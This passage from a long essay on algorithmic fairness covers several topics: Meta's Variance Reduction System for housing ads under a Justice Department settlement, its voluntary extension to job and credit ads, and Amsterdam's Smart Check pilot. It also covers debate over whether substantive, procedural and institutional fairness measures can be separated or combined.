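4. It raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users to reduce the variance, and keeps measuring for as long as the ad runs.

Suppose women account for 55% of the eligible audience's views and men for 45%, but women account for 70% of the housing ad's views and men for 30%. The variance is ½ × (15 + 15) = 15%, so 15% of the ad's views would have to move from women to men.

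The bids matter because ads compete in an auction each time a user has space for one. The winner is the ad with the highest total value:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

If a housing ad's bid is 10, the estimated chance 2% and the quality score 0.05, its total is 0.25, and it loses to a rival at 0.28. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total rises to 0.29 and the housing ad wins. A machine-learning model chooses whether to adjust each bid up or down. It receives only a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, not the user's race or sex, so it presumably has to rely on proxies. To measure the variance, Meta uses the sex people report and estimates race from surname and ZIP code.

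A group's eligible share depends on how many ads its members saw in the past month, so any earlier imbalance in Meta's delivery becomes part of the target. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that the target should not depend on past delivery.

Governance came from outside the company. In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on numerical targets, and a court was to oversee compliance until June 27, 2026. Every four months Meta had to report the share of housing ads whose variance was below 10% and below 5%. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid and the department accepted, checked the reports. Guidehouse's *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024:

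| Variance limit | Required, ads with at least 300 views | Achieved | Required, ads with more than 1,000 views | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets, and Guidehouse verified its compliance, as it had in the four earlier reports. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point. This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but both calculations started from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse also tested Meta's methods on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the cut-off for assigning people to a racial group. Meta set the cut-off at an estimated probability of 50%, which Guidehouse accepted as standard practice.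 According to Imana and colleagues, Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data, could do little to check the counts of views, and received no information about costs.

The experiments by Imana and colleagues, described earlier, tested the system independently. Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests on race without the system, but with it was below 10% in every test and below 5% in 15. The system had less to correct between men and women, because variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests on sex without it. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that the system had adjusted. This tends to make the system look more effective, though it is unlikely to account for such a large effect on race.

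The targets also left Meta a good deal of freedom. An ad with a thousand views counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could in principle meet the 81% target by adjusting small ads and leaving the largest 19% alone. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from a sample of almost 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion views. The largest 19% of ads accounted for 78.9% of the views. The researchers did not find that Meta chose ads this way, and housing ads may be less concentrated, but they want the reviewer to check. Meta could also meet the targets while fewer people saw the ads, which is what the researchers found in their experiments.

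Notice and appeal played almost no part here. People rarely know which ads they were not shown, so someone else has to look for the pattern.

The term of court oversight has passed, but neither side appears to have announced what happened when it ended. When the Clearinghouse last updated the case docket, in November 2025, it showed no filings after January 2023, so Meta and the department had not asked the court for an extension by then. The department's case page lists no reviewer's report later than the fifth, but the page was last updated in January 2025. In July 2026, Meta's announcement of the system still carried no notice of an end. In August, Meta's help pages still had a special category for housing, employment and financial ads, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. That suggests that advertisers still have to declare such ads, but not that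 Meta still adjusts who sees them. If the term ended on schedule, the eight targets no longer bind Meta, although the Fair Housing Act still does.

### Job advertisements beyond the settlement

The settlement covered only housing. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), Meta's own account, reports that the company voluntarily extended the system to US employment and credit ads in October 2023 and would extend it to housing and employment ads in Canada. No court had set targets for these ads.

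Imana and colleagues tested whether the voluntary version worked as well. They ran an ad for a hair product, which Meta's algorithm tended to show to Black women, under different labels. Without a label, Black users accounted for 60–65% of its views. With a housing label, their share fell to 43–44%, close to the estimated eligible share of 42%. With an employment or credit label, it was 55–60%, and the variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing. Meta had said publicly that it was using the same system for all three types of ad.

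European users had even less protection. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminated by sex, and France's Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion in October. The complaints drew on the Global Witness tests described earlier. Meta rejected the French decision. Neither body can fine a company or force it to change its system.

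Austin notes that Meta barred advertisers in the United States, Canada and certain European countries from targeting housing, employment or credit ads by age, sex or ZIP code. But this restricts only the advertiser's choices. If an employer asks Facebook to show a mechanic's job to every adult in Lyon, the delivery algorithm can still pick mostly men. The Variance Reduction System was designed to correct the delivery step, but Meta did not mention any plans to use it in Europe when it announced the system.

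Protection was therefore strongest for US housing ads, which were under court oversight and had binding targets and a reviewer. US job ads had the same technology but no published targets. Protection was weakest for European job ads, which had a restriction on advertisers and two findings that Meta was free to reject.

### What decided the outcomes

Most of the measures in Amsterdam did not stop the project. Leaving out sensitive features did not prevent bias, reweighing corrected it only in tests, and the official reviewers gave their approval. The Participation Council changed the list of features but not the decision to proceed. Smart Check ended because of evidence from real applications and an official who had the power to act on it and expected criticism for ignoring it. If the city had skipped the pilot, or treated it as a formality, the earlier tests would have supported a full launch.

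The Participation Council's main objection was that scoring every applicant is disproportionate when about 3% commit fraud, which would still apply if the error rates were equal. The bias figures gave the city a reason to stop, so it did not have to decide whether the scoring was disproportionate.

The city seems to have had no numerical limit for bias in the pilot, so the decision depended on judgement. Groot Wassink could weigh the model's poor performance and the reversed bias together, but a less cautious official could have carried on despite the same figures. Meta had much less room for interpretation, because the reviewer had eight numbers to check and the Justice Department could go to court if Meta missed one. Without those targets, the reports would have shown little more than that Meta had built a system. But the targets also determined what the reviewer looked at, so nobody had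 to ask how many different people saw a housing ad or what it cost to reach them.

Stopping was also easier for Amsterdam. Its caseworkers could take over again immediately, whereas Meta had to keep delivering housing ads by some method.

These two cases don't show that combining measures works better than using a single well-chosen one. Amsterdam and Meta each used several measures at once, so it is impossible to know how either system would have performed without one of them. Amsterdam was running a voluntary trial, while Meta was responding to a lawsuit. Both cases are also unusual in having left a public record, and organisations that combined the same measures and failed without publicity would be missing from the evidence. Nobody measured the outcomes that matter most, such as whether more Black families found homes.

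Meta's housing ads and its US job and credit ads come closest to a controlled comparison, because they used the same technology but only the housing ads had a binding target. Meta adjusted the job and credit ads much less, which suggests that enforcement made a difference. But the evidence comes from a single hair-product ad shown to three audiences, and Meta may have had other reasons for treating the categories differently.

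## Can the three be separated?

Whether substantive measures, procedural safeguards and organisational governance can be separated depends on what "separated" means. The word covers four questions:

- Definition: do the three kinds of measure require different things?
- Satisfaction: can an employer satisfy one kind and fail the others?
- Causation: does a change in one bring about a change in another?
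- Justification: can one kind make a decision fair without the others?

### Definition and satisfaction

The three kinds require different things, so an inspector would check each using different evidence. But how writers separate them depends partly on their theory of fairness. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, the philosopher Wilfried Hinsch (2026) counts equal predictive values as procedural fairness because, he argues, a score justifies treating people differently only if it is equally reliable for every group. An inspector would still check for equal predictive values in a table of results, as with any output constraint.

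An employer can satisfy any one kind of measure without satisfying the others. It could meet demographic parity by choosing carefully from group A and at random from group B, which Carey and Wu call "laziness". It could give every rejected applicant reasons and a review while still selecting 45% of A and 24% of B. Or it could appoint a manager for the model and hold quarterly reviews without ever changing anything.

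### How process and results affect each other

Hinsch calls procedural fairness and distributive justice logically independent, but one could still affect the other in practice. Wang, Huang, Tang and Yao studied this in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*. They judged a model's process with the test described earlier, which gives a score near 1 if similar people from two groups get similar explanations. They judged its results by the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. They used one synthetic and six real datasets, including Adult Income and COMPAS. Three of the real datasets had only small gaps in their labels, so they resampled those three to widen the gaps.

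They first needed a way to train a model to reason consistently. Their method pairs each person with the most similar person in the other group and minimises

prediction loss + α × average difference between the attributions of each pair

Compared with ordinary training, this raised the average consistency score from 0.158 to 0.917 and narrowed the average gap in results from 19.1 to 12.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.5%, and training took about twice as long.

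A negative α does the opposite and trains a model to treat similar people differently. The researchers also made "unbiased" versions of the real datasets by rewriting the features to hide information about group membership. To train inconsistent models on these, they had to add a group label back, either the true one or a random one. For the synthetic data, they simply generated a version with equal base rates. The gaps in results were as follows:

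| Data | Model's reasoning | Gap in positive predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Consistent | 0.2 to 5.3 |
| Biased | Consistent | 0.4 to 26.1 |
| Unbiased | Deliberately inconsistent | 12.4 to 46.6 |
| Biased | Deliberately inconsistent | 14.6 to 34.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that biased data and an unfair process each produce unequal results, and that the process matters more. The first conclusion is sound, but the second is doubtful because they deliberately made the models unfair and chose how unfair to make them. With the same negative α, the gap was larger on all six real datasets for the cleaned data with the true group label than for the biased originals. The sizes of these gaps therefore reflect the experimental settings more than the relative importance of data and process in ordinary models.

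"Biased" data here means data in which one group has more positive labels. In the synthetic data, the base rates were about 65% and 35%. The consistent model got a perfect score of 1.0 but still had a 22-point gap in selection rates, which the formula given earlier explains. The model was right about 87% of the time, so TPR − FPR was about 0.74, and 0.74 × 0.30 is 0.22. The same thing happens in the hiring example. The experiment can't show whether unequal base rates are an error in the records, an injustice in society or neither.

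COMPAS was an exception to the general improvement. Training for consistency raised the score from 0.62 to 0.98, but the gap grew from 23.9 to 26.1 points, about twice the gap in the data. This is probably because a yes-or-no cut-off can magnify a modest difference between groups.

The clearest causal evidence comes from a simpler experiment, in which the researchers trained a linear model on group membership and features only weakly related to it, then changed the weight on group membership by hand. The gap widened when the weight favoured the group that the data already favoured, but first shrank and then grew again when it favoured the other group. Equal results can therefore come from two opposite biases that cancel out.

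Methods that target equal results seem to work this way. Wang and colleagues tried three, including reductions and adversarial debiasing. All three narrowed the gap substantially, but the consistency score stayed close to zero on most datasets and fell on the two where it had been fairly high. The attributions showed that the models now favoured the disadvantaged group. Popoola and Sheppard similarly found that, with reductions, the gap in error rates shrank while the reasoning gap grew. Training for consistency instead brought the influence of group membership close to zero and left whatever gap came from the data.

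If an ordinary model favours the advantaged group, correcting its process and equalising its results initially require the same change. Once that favouritism is gone, equalising the results further requires favouring the other group. Wang and colleagues prefer to correct the data and then train a consistent model. This is attractive if the data contain errors that someone can identify. But hiding group information may also hide information about who is qualified, and they give no accuracy figures for the cleaned datasets.

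Their experiments did not involve organisations. The closest evidence on organisations comes from Cowgill and colleagues' study of engineers, in which better data reduced bias more than a reminder did.

### Putting results first

Experiments cannot settle whether one kind of measure is enough to justify a decision. People who put results first see procedures as tools. In their view, a court should hear both sides because this makes wrongful convictions rarer, and it should use another method if that would work better. Corbett-Davies and Goel hold a version of this view. As *Proceed with Caution* (Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, 2021) describes it, a model should include protected characteristics when they improve its assessment of risk, because this can increase the total benefit to society.

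The best argument for putting results first is that a good procedure can coexist with a terrible result. A hospital could have told every patient about the health-risk score that used cost as a measure of illness, explained it and offered an appeal. The hospital would still have passed over many sick Black patients, because few would have had reason to suspect that cost was a poor measure of illness. Under a popular account by Norman Daniels and James Sabin, a health service allocates care fairly if it follows a reasonable and accountable process. Heinrichs argues in *Hammer or Measuring Tape* that research on algorithmic fairness shows that this account needs amending.

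But anyone who judges by results needs a standard for good results, and people disagree about the standard. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach add that something is lost if people cannot examine the reasons for a decision, even when the decision is right.

### Putting procedure first

Pure procedural justice suits a lottery among equally qualified applicants, but rarely a predictive model, which can be wrong about people.

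An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, makes a different argument for procedure. It draws on Rawls's idea that free people are "self-authenticating sources" of claims, meaning that they are entitled to make claims on their own behalf and have others answer them. A system that governs by prediction offers them no justification, so it may be unfair even if its data are unbiased and its outcomes equal. The argument is strongest for decisions by a state, which people cannot avoid. It is weaker for the initial screening of 200 job applicants, where a human recruiter would also be predicting and might give no reasons.

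Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach start from the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment. They imagine a lender whose model predicts default accurately and gives the same verdict to everyone with the same risk. Three applications carry the same risk. The first is from a single mother whose career has gaps because she had no affordable childcare. The second is from a couple in a district where lenders once refused loans to Black residents and where public services are still poor. The third is from someone who has faced no such disadvantage. The model treats all three alike, but Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach deny that the cases are alike, because injustice helped to cause the risk in the first two and not in the third.

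Deleting race from the data wouldn't help. Neighbourhoods that lenders once avoided are now hotter because they have more paving and fewer trees, so even average temperature can be a proxy for past discrimination. Deletion would also make it harder to see how much that discrimination affected the result.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach therefore want lenders to collect information about such injustice and to treat a model's output with caution. A loan officer who decides how to treat someone based only on a score commits what they call "doxastic negligence", or carelessness in forming beliefs. They think the officer should consider other loan terms, ask whether a refusal would hurt one applicant more than another, and give the applicant the benefit of the doubt if the effect of injustice is unclear. They argue that this would not paralyse lenders, because a lender can still act, for instance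 by approving more loans, as long as it stays ready to revise its decisions.

They show convincingly that treating like cases alike requires a judgement about which differences matter, but this also prevents their procedure from being sufficient on its own. They acknowledge that the maxim needs further moral principles and that procedural justice does not guarantee just outcomes. Their remedy also relies on careful human deliberation, and the experiments on human review described earlier give little reason to expect it without better training and incentives.

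### Putting institutions first

Other writers think that arguments about a model's results or procedures start too late. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, blame abstraction, the habit in computer science of describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. They name five traps that result. In hiring, the traps might look like this:

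- Framing: the employer tests the model's scores but not the recruiters who overrule them.
- Portability: a vendor sells a model built for one country's labour market in another.
- Formalism: the team treats equal true positive rates as the whole meaning of fairness, which people also understand in terms of procedure and context.
- Ripple effect: recruiters stop reading applications carefully once they have a score.
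- Solutionism: the employer buys a better model when a training scheme would have helped more.

Selbst and colleagues suggest that designers focus on process instead of finished solutions, and treat people and institutions as part of the system. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns the traps into questions for developers, such as whether a technology will devalue things that nobody can quantify. *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* (2021) similarly criticises research that considers values only through metrics calculated on a fixed dataset.

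Green develops this position furthest. He calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness" because it examines one decision in isolation. His main example is predicting which defendants will reoffend before trial. Even with perfect predictions, courts would jail Black defendants at a higher rate if past and present discrimination had created conditions that made them more likely to offend. Equalised odds and predictive parity would not reveal this problem, because a perfect model satisfies both, but demographic parity would.

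His alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", has three steps:

1. Ask whether the differences between groups reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the usual fairness criteria are appropriate.
2. Look for reforms on either side of the decision. A "relational" reform reduces the difference between groups before the decision, for example through better education or housing. A "structural" reform reduces the harm to people who receive an unfavourable decision, for example by offering high-risk defendants support instead of detaining them.
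3. Ask whether an algorithm would help with those reforms. It might, for instance, help a state to clear old criminal records. Often the answer will be no.

In the hiring example, a relational reform would ease the mathematical conflict. Suppose a training scheme raised the number of qualified applicants in B from 20 to 35. With the same error rates, the model would select about 34 or 35 people from B instead of 24. The impact ratio would rise from 0.53 to 0.77, and B's positive predictive value would rise from 67% to 81%, compared with 89% in A. If B had 50 qualified applicants, as A does, the model would meet every criterion in the earlier table.

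A structural reform leaves the conflict in place but makes it matter less. An error in a risk score, for example, does less damage when a high score no longer leads to jail. According to Green, several US jurisdictions stopped seeking to detain people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and saw no increase in reoffending.

Green describes this as an escape from the impossibility of fairness, but it is one only for someone who can change schools, housing or the law. An employer with posts to fill next month could pay for training or create more places, but it still has to decide whom to interview now. Green's first step is still useful, because the employer may learn that a different threshold would do little good.

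### Giving each its own job

Hinsch requires both procedural fairness, which concerns whether an individual was treated equally, and distributive justice, which concerns the burdens on individuals and the shares of groups. It may be unfair that Peter holds a higher post than the better-qualified Mary, even if women are not under-represented in senior jobs. A shortage of women in those jobs can also be unjust, even if every promotion was fair, because senior people make decisions that affect everyone and their interests influence those decisions.

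Hinsch also denies that procedural fairness involves a choice between conflicting criteria. Error rates are conditional on what people are really like, which the employer does not know when it decides, whereas predictive values are conditional on the model's prediction, which it does know. He concludes that equal predictive values are the only formal test of procedural fairness. Otherwise, he warns, developers can go "fairness shopping" by picking whichever criterion suits their business.

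By his test, the hiring model is unfair to rejected applicants from A, even though its error rates are the same in both groups. The harm comes from rejection, so the relevant figure is the share of rejected applicants who were qualified, which is 18% in A and 5% in B.

Hinsch accepts that unequal error rates raise questions of distributive justice, so the conflict between criteria becomes one between procedural fairness and distributive justice. He leaves the question of how large a burden on individuals is acceptable to common sense and a fair political process. The view that each kind of measure has its own function is still the most plausible of the four, but those functions depend on one another.

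### The case for combining them

If mathematics can't determine which of the conflicting criteria to use, people have to choose, and they need a procedure for doing so. Green regards this as a political task and would extend democratic control to the decision whether to use an algorithm at all. An employer that lets one engineer pick the metric also has a procedure, though a poor one. This argument supports giving people a say in the rules, but it doesn't by itself support a right to appeal against each decision.

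The argument that appeals need a standard of error is stronger. The hiring model rejects 131 people, of whom 14 are qualified. A perfect reviewer who examined every rejection would reverse those 14 and uphold 89% of the decisions. A lazy reviewer who reversed 14 decisions at random would also uphold 89%, but on average only one or two of the reversals would go to qualified people. The records of the two reviews could look equally thorough. The employer can tell the reviews apart only if it has independent evidence of who is qualified, such as later performance in a similar job.

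Even an employer that chooses by lottery, where there is no correct winner, needs a standard for deciding who may enter and someone to check that the draw was honest.

Finally, a metric or a review is useful only if someone can act on it. Amsterdam's Smart Check ended because an official had the authority to stop it. A company's own governance isn't strictly necessary to compel a change, since that power can come from outside, as it did when a court settlement bound Meta. But someone inside the company still has to make the change and keep it working.

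### The case against combining them

Some measures obstruct each other. Separate thresholds for different groups can equalise error rates but, as Green also warns, they often amount to disparate treatment. The US Justice Department's 2026 opinion further increases the risk for employers. Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) use a recruitment example in *Bias Mitigation Methods* to show that existing methods can face problems under discrimination and data protection law in the EU, the UK and the United States. They propose that developers publish each new method with a checklist covering such issues.

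The conflict is between particular measures, not whole approaches. An employer can advertise more widely, correct a bad label or choose the fairer of two equally accurate models while holding every applicant to the same threshold. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach go further and argue that a fair procedure need not ignore race, and that ignoring it can make the procedure less fair. This may be right as moral philosophy, but it wouldn't protect an employer in court. If an employer can close the remaining gap between groups only by using group membership, it has to choose between equal results and equal treatment, however many safeguards it adds.

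Another danger is symbolic compliance, a concept from the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on US civil rights law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so many created visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. These signalled compliance whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted. Edelman later argued that judges had come to accept the mere existence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment. A company with an AI ethics board, an appeals form and a published audit could benefit in the same way, and its managers might stop asking about results.

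Edelman also saw a more hopeful possibility, that an office's staff may become advocates for its official purpose. Employers and courts can make this more likely by asking what a procedure has changed, for example how many wrong decisions it reversed and for whom. Symbolic compliance is therefore a good objection to procedures without measured results, and a reason to combine the two. But results can be symbolic too. With the college's early-warning system, the figures converged but students gained nothing.

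Combined duties also take more time and money. If a third of the 131 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took 45 minutes, the employer would spend about 33 hours on reviews, and an audit or a committee would add to the expense. It can also become unclear who is responsible when a gap persists, because the analyst can point out that the model met its metric, the reviewer that every appeal followed the rules, and the committee that it read both reports.

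An employer can reduce the confusion by deciding in advance who must act on each kind of failure. The cost is harder to avoid, especially for small firms. It makes sense to spend more where a wrong decision does more harm, and to drop any report that goes only to people who can't change the model.
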